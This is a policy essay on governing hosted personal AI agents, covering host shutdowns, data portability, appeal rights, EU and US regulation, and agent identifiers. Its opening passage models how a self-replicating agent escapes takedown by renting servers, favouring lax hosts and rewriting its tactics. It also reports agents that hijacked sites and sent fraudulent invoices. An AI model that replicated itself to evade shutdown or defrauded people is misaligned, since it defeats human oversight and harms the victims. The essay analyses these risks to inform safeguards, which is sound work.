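The host loses this power at the third level, where the agent rents new servers and starts copies of itself. Qu and colleagues state the condition for survival as a race: λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where the first term is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which companies remove them. (At the fourth level, the agent also rewrites its own tools and tactics when companies get better at stopping it.)

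As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 copies of an agent and each starts another every ten days on average. If hosts take an average of five days to remove a copy, about five copies will remain after a month. If they take 20 days, there will be about 450.

Uneven enforcement is a bigger problem. Suppose new copies are split equally between strict hosts, which take five days to remove a copy, and hosts that never remove anything. The copies at the lax hosts keep multiplying, and the total eventually grows by about 6% a day. If the agent learns to avoid strict hosts, growth approaches 10% a day. A good off switch at one host therefore does very little against an agent that can choose another, beyond making it spend time and money on the move.

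A copy of an agent still needs a model, however. If it uses a model that only the developer runs, such as Claude, the developer can cut off every copy it can identify at every host. If it uses a model with downloadable weights, no developer can cut the copies off, but somebody has to pay for hardware to run the model. Ball considers this cost the only built-in limit on agents copying themselves endlessly.

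People disagree about whether such agents are close. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, and cited a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is weak evidence that such agents are far off. The partial examples in the paper are better evidence of how close they are. One is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Most agents of this kind rely on one source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies. Ball thinks that today's best models may already have the necessary abilities, and reports meeting well-funded people who intend to release such agents.

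Ball calls their arrival inevitable and opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push agents that might have earned money legally into crime. He would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, so that companies could refuse to deal with known criminal agents and freeze their assets. This would help hosts, which currently can't tell whether a new customer is an agent that another host removed yesterday. But it would not have been enough in July, because the four accounts that the agents entered belonged to other people and would probably have passed an identity check.

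Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Reducing prevalence is more useful than that may suggest, because fewer harmful agents would mean fewer people defrauded. But a few remaining agents could still do serious damage, as networks of hijacked computers have done.

For personal agents, the more immediate danger is that an attacker hijacks an ordinary agent with access to a bank card. The attacker could have the translator's agent rent a server in her name and start a second copy there. If her host paused the original, the copy would keep running until she noticed the charge and got the server closed. The host's engineer should therefore search the log for purchases of computing power before telling her the problem is over.

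### When the host itself shuts down

Customers can also lose an agent that has done nothing wrong if its host closes. KiloClaw is the best-known case, though it may not have closed completely. ClawBeat's *When to pay for a managed AI agent* (2026) reported on 5 September that KiloClaw had stopped accepting new users but existing agents were still running. A banner announced the end of the service but gave no date. ClawBeat's *Is KiloClaw Worth $55/Month After Anaconda’s Acquisition?* (2026) links the decision to the software company Anaconda's purchase of KiloClaw's parent in July.

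These are machine-written summaries of blog posts, and neither cites any announcement from Kilo except the banner. A third summary, ClawBeat's *Managed OpenClaw Costs $55/Month, Self-Hosting Costs $6* (2026), appeared two days later and describes the service as still on sale. The closure to new customers is probably real, since two posts by different writers report it. It is unknown when the existing agents will stop, if they haven't already. A shutdown could affect many people, since VentureBeat reported that KiloClaw had more than 25,000 users about a month after its general release.

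In April, Kilo promised that customers could "export or delete everything at any time". According to the same page, customers could not use direct SSH, the usual way of logging in to a remote machine, and could run commands only through the agent. A customer whose agent had stopped would therefore have needed Kilo's dashboard or support staff to retrieve her files. Moving an agent to Kilo was easier, because Kilo had a feature for importing the personality and memory files of a self-hosted OpenClaw agent.

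### Taking an agent elsewhere

In principle, an OpenClaw agent is easy to move. *Migrating OpenClaw to a new machine*, the project's migration guide as reproduced by OpenSkyNet, tells users to copy two folders. One holds the settings, logins, conversations and channel connections, and the other holds the workspace, including the agent's memory and instructions. *v2026.10.1* (2026), OpenClaw's release notes for an October version, lists full backups as a new feature, which should help customers whose hosts let them use it.

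Changing to different software loses more. Hermes, the rival program that appeared in the attacks on 27 companies, has a tool for importing OpenClaw agents. It transfers the personality file, the memory, the notes about the user, the skills and some messaging settings, according to its developer, Nous Research. The tool leaves out API keys unless the user specifically asks for them, according to Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*. This is a sensible default because it's easy to leave copies of keys behind during a migration.

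Even a perfect copy of the files would not restore all the translator's connections. She gave the old host's registered app permission to access her Gmail, so a new host with its own app would have to ask her again. If the old host supplied the model key, as KiloClaw did by default, she would also need a new key. Reconnecting eight accounts might take an hour, which is inconvenient but would hardly stop her from switching hosts.

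Her memory files lock her in more strongly, because they contain months of corrections that she would otherwise have to repeat. Developer hosts make these files particularly hard to move. Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* explains that an agent's personal data sits mainly in the software around the model, and that developers sell this software and the model as a single service. It calls progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete". Claude can import and export memory, and Google has published guidance on bringing chat histories into Gemini. But an agent's files, permissions and working habits include much more than a chat history, and they have no common format. A user who can't view her Dot's individual memories would struggle to check whether an export is complete.

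### Notice and appeal

Other companies have given more reasonable notice of a closure than the 24 hours in Gcore's beta terms. Tiller (2026), which hosts servers, stopped taking orders on 5 June and scheduled its shutdown for 4 August, with reminders 30 days, one week and 24 hours before. It planned to purge any remaining data on 3 September. OpenAI let people keep exporting their work after it closed its video app Sora on 26 April, but did not promise a final export period before permanent deletion (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

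The access tokens stored by a host of personal agents do not expire when the company closes, and whoever ends up with its old servers or backups could use them. The host should cancel every access grant it can on its last day and send customers a list of the grants they must cancel themselves.

A customer whose agent the host has stopped on suspicion needs to know quickly. Most alarms are false, so the host will stop the agents of many honest people. It can't warn them beforehand without also alerting fraudsters and hijackers, but it can tell them immediately afterwards. It should not rely on email alone, because an attacker who controls a customer's mailbox could delete the message before the customer sees it. A text message to the customer's phone would be safer.

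The message should state when the host stopped the agent, which of the six acts it performed, roughly why, and whether anyone has touched her data. She should be able to get a second decision within a day from someone who didn't make the first, and to download her files while she waits, unless she stole them. If the host was wrong, it should give her a list of the jobs that did not run. It should also check the schedule before restarting the agent so that, for example, three days of postponed reminders don't go to her clients at once.

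How much evidence the host needs should depend on how easily it can undo the act. Pausing the agent, cutting its network access or blocking its model would make an innocent translator miss a few emails, so one credible alarm is enough. Revoking the agent's credentials would make her spend an hour reconnecting accounts, which is still a minor burden if a thief may have copied them. Deletion is permanent, and a host that has already paused the agent and revoked its credentials gains almost nothing by deleting it quickly, so it can wait until she has had her appeal.

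## Regulating agents through their hosts

A host mostly decides for itself when to pause an agent, how long to keep its logs and what to do about a customer it suspects. A government could make some of those decisions for it, and could enforce them at a few companies instead of in millions of homes. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Hosts are few, and officials can find them.
2. Hosts can see or stop much of the conduct that causes harm.
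3. Duties on hosts cost less than the same duties on every user.
4. Enough of the risky activity will stay with regulated hosts instead of moving elsewhere.

The argument for regulating agents through their hosts adapts an older one about companies that rent out computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments oversee the most advanced AI models partly through these companies, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They calculated that a training run large enough to trigger the American reporting rules of 2023 would take 90 days on about 60,000 of the best chips then available. Few companies could supply that many, and a developer trying to hide a next-generation run would have to split it among more than ten companies. By contrast, an always-on agent needs only a computer as small as a Raspberry Pi and access to a model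 running elsewhere.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the argument holds for running models as well as training them, but that nobody has worked out how to apply it in practice. Companies that train large models are few and commit to long jobs, whereas a running model receives a large number of small requests, many of them from other software.

### Testing the premises

Meta, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic probably run most hosted agents, and officials can easily find them. The many independent hosts are harder to track because anyone can start one with free software and rented servers. But those that sell to the public have to advertise and take payments, which makes them visible to officials too. A registration rule would mainly miss tiny hosts, which put few people at risk, and hosts that criminals set up for each other, which regulators most want to find.

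Hosts can also see and stop much of what an agent does, since tool calls, network traffic and the customer's account all pass through their systems. They can intervene more precisely than the compute providers Heim and colleagues had in mind. A compute provider can easily cut off a customer, but it can't pick out one dangerous program without seeing the customer's code. An agent host installed the code, so if a poisoned skill spreads, the host can disable that skill on every agent and leave the agents running. Hosts can't recall tokens a thief has already copied or stop a second copy of the agent elsewhere, which is the usual objection to regulating them. This limits what a regulator can expect, but a duty on hosts can be worthwhile even if it prevents only part of the harm.

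A more serious objection is that the regulator would depend on the host's honesty, because a host that writes its own logs can leave things out. Ansari rated twenty ways of overseeing models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial service. Those fifteen count as ready only if the company cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and none of the twenty was adequate against a company backed by a capable state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

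Whether it is cheaper to put duties on hosts than on their users depends on the host's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that audits and reports cost any host €200,000 a year. A host with 10 million customers pays 2 cents per customer, one with 10,000 pays €20, and one with 19 pays more than €10,000. If the alternative takes an hour of each user's time, worth €20, regulating the host is cheaper only if it has more than 10,000 customers. Customers of small hosts connect the same mailboxes and bank cards as everyone else, so rather than exempt these hosts, a regulator would do better to give them a short list of cheap duties, such as cancelling every access grant when they close, and keep the audits for large hosts.

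The weakest premise is that risky activity will stay on regulated hosts. OpenClaw is free, a rented server costs a few euros a month, and the attacker behind the 27 break-ins used no host. Rules in one country may also send customers to hosts in another. Heim and colleagues suggested making access to advanced chips conditional on joining an international scheme, but this would not pressure foreign agent hosts, which need only ordinary servers.

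Displacement can make an otherwise good security rule increase overall risk. In the earlier invented comparison, attackers took over about 2% of hosted agents a year and 5% of self-run ones. Suppose a rule cuts the hosted rate to 1.5% but raises prices, and a share *s* of customers leave to run their own agents. The average risk across the original customers becomes 1.5% × (1 − *s*) + 5% × *s*. This exceeds the original 2% if more than one-seventh of customers (about 14%) leave, assuming they are no more careful than other self-hosters.

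How many customers leave a host depends on the kind of duty it must meet. A duty to replace stolen keys quickly gives honest customers no reason to leave unless it raises the price a lot, but fraudsters have a strong reason to avoid a host that must check identities and read logs. The argument therefore works well for duties that protect customers and much less well for duties that police them.

### Four roles for a company without a data centre

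Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell ready-made software, though they thought the same roles might help if governments wanted to regulate such services. A managed agent is a borderline case, because the customer buys a ready-made program that can write and run its own programs.

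An independent host can secure only part of the system its agents run on. Agento rents its servers from Hetzner, so it can't control physical access to them or replace faulty chips. It is responsible for the runtime, the stored tokens and the control plane, and the October attackers got in through systems like these.

Record keeping is the oversight role that agent hosts are technically best suited to, but it also raises the most serious privacy problems. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep high-level records, such as how much computing a company had used, and pointed out that privacy law protects companies less than it protects people. But most of an agent host's customers are individuals, and its records include their personal correspondence.

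Verifying what an agent is used for is harder. A compute provider can often tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model, without reading the customer's content. Even for that task, Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Such data can't show whether 400 invoices sent by an agent are fraudulent. A host could reliably verify simpler things, such as who pays for an agent and whether every agent has the latest security patch.

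In the original proposal, the enforcer's power comes from controlling the data centre. An independent host, which runs its agents on another company's servers, can still pause any agent it administers. If the host refuses an order, the regulator can turn to the server owner, but the owner may be unable to stop one agent without stopping them all.

AI developers that host agents can fill all four roles, which creates a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues worried that an AI company with its own data centres would have good reason to misreport its own activities, and suggested outside inspections and whistleblower protections. OpenAI would similarly be verifying its own model, runtime and paying customers.

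### Six possible duties

| Duty on the host | Harm it addresses | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | one break-in that exposes every customer | meeting the standard only on paper |
| Breach notice | stolen credentials that customers don't know to cancel | not looking hard for breaches |
| Customer identification | fraudsters who return under new names | borrowed or stolen identities; a rented server |
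| Agent identifiers | harm that nobody can trace to an agent or its owner | agents that pass as human users |
| Incident reports | failures that other hosts could have avoided | a narrow definition of "incident" |
| Stop orders | an agent that is still doing harm | a copy of the agent at another host |

The case is strongest for security standards and breach notice, because they address the danger that hosting itself creates. The EU already has both. Its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies in listed sectors to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The list includes cloud computing services, defined broadly enough that a managed OpenClaw service probably qualifies. But NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than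 €10 million in turnover, and many independent hosts are probably that small. The EU's data-protection law also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, without exempting small companies, and requires companies to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

Both deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the breach. Mittwald took eight days to notice its intruder, so the 24-hour deadline would not have started until then. With only a deadline, hosts may have a reason to look less carefully for breaches, so the deadline should be paired with a security standard that requires hosts to monitor their own systems.

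Customer identification has made less progress. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and Lu still described the rule as a draft that autumn. A final version might not have covered agent hosts, because the rule concerned infrastructure on which customers run software of their own choosing. It would not have covered Americans who used American hosts to commit fraud.

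A host that takes bank cards already knows roughly who its customers are. Stricter identity checks would make it harder for a fraudster to return after a suspension, but they would not stop a hijacked agent, because its owner would pass any check.

Incident reports could teach hosts about each other's mistakes, but existing laws require very few. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These are events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risks. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and OpenAI said nothing about either until outside researchers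 found out.

None of October's break-ins at hosting companies came close to those thresholds. A useful rule for hosts would need a much lower threshold, such as any event in which an intruder used a single credential to get into more than one customer's agent. Someone would also have to act on the reports, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a warning that they may remain inside state agencies that lack the authority and expertise to do so.

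The duty to obey stop orders is the least developed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act's code of practice for the most powerful models doesn't discuss emergency stops for agents. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the company that supplies such a system may know too little about the underlying model to provide that oversight. An independent host that runs someone else's model would have this problem.

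Most personal agents probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The financial entries in that class cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not payments. The class therefore probably doesn't include agents that carry out financial transactions, although *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), which draws on the experience of one agent platform, expects it to. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. The same paper proposes a simpler baseline that doesn't depend on the risk class, in which every hosted agent would have a log that nobody can alter and a way to reach a human.

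### Does a host merely store information?

In Europe, many of an agent host's legal duties and protections depend on whether it counts as a "hosting service" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Hosting services are not liable for illegal material that they store for a user, as long as they don't know about it or act quickly once they do. In return, they must let anyone report illegal material and must give reasons when they suspend a customer. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users store.

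The definition covers services that store information provided by a user at that user's request. The contracts the translator uploads to her agent clearly qualify. The agent's memory files are a less clear case, because the agent wrote them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of the chatbot they create. They reason that people who use a service implicitly ask it to store whatever it needs in order to work. That reasoning would also cover memory files.

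It does not easily apply to the 400 fraudulent emails, because the agent wrote and sent them, and sending an email is an act rather than a stored item. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the legal protection for platforms that let users generate posts with AI depends on the information having come from somebody else, which is harder to maintain when the platform's own system produced it.

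A host could reply that a company renting out servers isn't the author of emails sent by a customer's script, and that an agent is just a script written in English. This is a good argument for Hostinger's self-hosting plan but a weaker one for a managed agent. European courts have refused the protection to intermediaries whose active role gave them knowledge of, or control over, the material, and a managed host chooses the software version and can change what the agent is able to do. The argument is weakest for OpenAI, whose model would have written the emails. The most reasonable answer is that an agent host stores its customers' files but does more than store data when their agents act, and that a developer host does more than an independent one.

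If an agent host doesn't count as a hosting service under the DSA, it loses its protection from liability, and its customers lose the DSA's bar on general monitoring. A court that ruled this way to help fraud victims could make it easier for governments to demand that hosts read every customer's mail, although privacy law would still set limits. Lawmakers could avoid this by including the same bar in any new rule for agent hosts, whatever a court decides about liability.

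The DSA's reporting procedure would also need adapting. Removing an illegal post solves the problem, but deleting a sent email from the host's disk doesn't unsend it, so a valid report would have to lead the host to pause the agent. The procedure is worth keeping because anyone can use it, including the 400 recipients, who would probably notice the fraud before the host did. *The Law of Stop* finds that AI laws leave out bystanders as a source of legally valid knowledge.

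Even if a host lost the protection, a victim would still need a law to sue under. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, are due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, victims can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not for money they send to a fraudster. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue.

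### China's limits and the White House Accord

China and the United States have both acted on powerful agents in 2026, and neither regulated the independent hosts.

In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, including on office computers, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. This approach regulates the organisation that uses the agent. It is easy to enforce, because employers control their own computers, and it protects the places where a hijacked agent could do the most damage. It does not protect people who work for themselves, such as freelance translators. The restrictions were not an attempt to suppress agents generally. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw, and *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be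 Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that nearly every major Chinese technology company has launched an equivalent product.

The American measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

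The six include all five developer hosts that sell personal agents, but no independent host. Judged by number of users, the developer hosts are probably the right place to start. Using outside auditors is also a sensible way to address the conflict of interest a company has when it verifies itself. How much the audits help agent users depends on the standards, which could require auditors to examine how Meta stores ten million people's mailbox tokens or could cover only how it tests its models.

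### The case against relying on hosts

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue against leaving agents in the hands of large companies. They distinguish "platform agents", which a company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users. An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

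They argue that digital platforms already watch their users, favour their own products, decide what people pay attention to and enforce rules that users had no part in making, and that an agent that reads a person's mail and shops for them would make each of these easier. It would have as much information about its user as a close friend, so it could manipulate that person individually instead of nudging millions slightly. Users would find it harder to leave as the agent gathered more information about them. According to FitzGerald, favouritism would also be hard to spot, because an agent often presents a single recommendation where a search engine shows a page of alternatives.

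Regulating agents through their hosts could also give the state control over people's agents and access to their data. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, points out that governments already ask private companies to do things that governments may not do themselves. American law enforcement bought flight records from airlines to avoid needing warrants, until public scrutiny ended the practice. Boulos works for a company that makes agent tools and would gain from the access rights he proposes, but the example doesn't depend on that interest. If the law required hosts to stop agents on request and keep logs, a government could ask a host to stop a journalist's agent or hand over months of logs that reveal the journalist's sources.

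Law can limit this danger. Lu argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require reports of routine facts such as computing use and payment details. Forcing a provider to open customers' encrypted data could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to build a decryption tool could violate free speech. For agents, this suggests a rule that hosts routinely report numbers and events but hand over content only with a warrant. Customers of an ordinary cloud company can keep their own encryption keys, but an agent's software has to read its customers' data to work, so customers of an agent host may have less protection in practice.

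Commercial misuse needs a different remedy, such as Google refusing to let a host's app connect to Gmail. Google already requires outside security assessments for many apps that read mail and store it on their servers. This is a promising way to regulate hosts abroad, since a host in any country needs Google's permission to connect. But Google also sells Gemini Spark and could use the same power against rivals. FitzGerald describes a comparable case in which Meta blocked competing AI assistants from WhatsApp until Italian and European competition authorities intervened.

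One remedy is to require companies that run agents to be legally separate from companies that sell to the agents' owners. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar EU rule, which requires data brokers to be legally separate from any company that uses the data. That rule would cover an agent platform that brokered its users' data for training other agents, and the Commission's proposed reform would keep the rule but move it to another law. Separating hosts from sellers would address much of what Kapoor and colleagues fear, but it would also rule out the developer hosts' present business model.

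Fixed costs make the problem worse, because Meta could easily afford a €200,000 compliance bill that would put a small host out of business. Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build user-centred agents with open models, but do not expect many people to build their own. Heavy compliance duties would fall on those small companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledged the same risk for compute providers.

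Kapoor and colleagues also concede that an economy of independent agents would be freer but "also riskier", that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that advocates might embolden malicious users. FitzGerald adds that splitting the runtime from the model leaves users with security work that a single company would otherwise do.

The two positions are closer than they look. An independent host that ran agents on protected hardware, with an audited release process, would come close to the encrypted private cloud that Kapoor and colleagues want, and security duties would help customers trust it. Their argument does rule out using hosts to monitor everyone, but displacement makes that a poor plan anyway.

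### A name for every agent

Dean Ball wants every agent to have a lasting identifier, much like an American's Social Security number. This could make it possible to hold people responsible for agents without relying on any one host. If an agent acted for a person, the other parties to a transaction could see whose agent it was. An agent without an owner would be allowed to trade until it broke the law. Ball wants people to remain free to speak anonymously online, but not to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

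The translator's host might check who she is and issue her agent a credential that identifies that particular agent, lists what it may do and expires soon. A shop would check the credential before accepting an order. If the agent started sending fraudulent invoices, a recipient could report the agent's identifier, and the host could revoke the credential. These steps match the three uses in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026): recognising an agent, tracing its actions afterwards and intervening when it does harm.

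*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for each running agent, not just for its type or model, because thousands of agents may run the same version of OpenClaw. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would have companies also check who can pause an agent or revoke its authority, so the 400 recipients would know whom to contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises work by Chan and colleagues, who would go further and build ways to undo an agent's actions.

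Kapoor and colleagues also want credentials, because "you cannot govern what you cannot identify". Their credentials would probably replace the owner's name with an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company when something goes wrong. That is better for the translator than Ball's version. If every shop saw the same permanent number with her name attached, the shops could combine their records into a history of her life. If each shop saw a different identifier, which only the issuer could link to her, a victim could still find her through a court.

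Identifiers could also cover agents that host regulation can't. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could get an identifier from any approved issuer, much as website owners get security certificates. If only large hosts could issue identifiers, the scheme would push users towards those hosts.

Labels on agents work only if somebody checks them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring businesses to verify agents' credentials, as banks verify customers, and suggests making businesses jointly liable if they don't. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. An agent could evade the check by using its owner's browser session, which would make it look like a human customer. Developers could train models to identify themselves, but the same paper acknowledges that not all would, and that users could get around the training.

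Honest owners may also have a reason to hide their agents. Boulos reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and a reliable label on agents would make such blocking easier. A law that requires agents to identify themselves should therefore also limit a platform's right to block them, or many owners will remove the label.

This is at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents in February 2026, but its standards are normally voluntary. In April, *AI Identity* found no federal law on the subject and no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent. Ball doubts that the US government could build the system, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He thinks a start-up or non-profit may have to build it.

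Even with a finished credential system, hosts would still need to watch for hijacked agents. A hijacked agent has a valid credential, so a shop that checks the credential learns whose agent is placing the order but not who is giving the agent its instructions. The host is still the company most likely to notice that the instructions are coming from someone other than the agent's owner.
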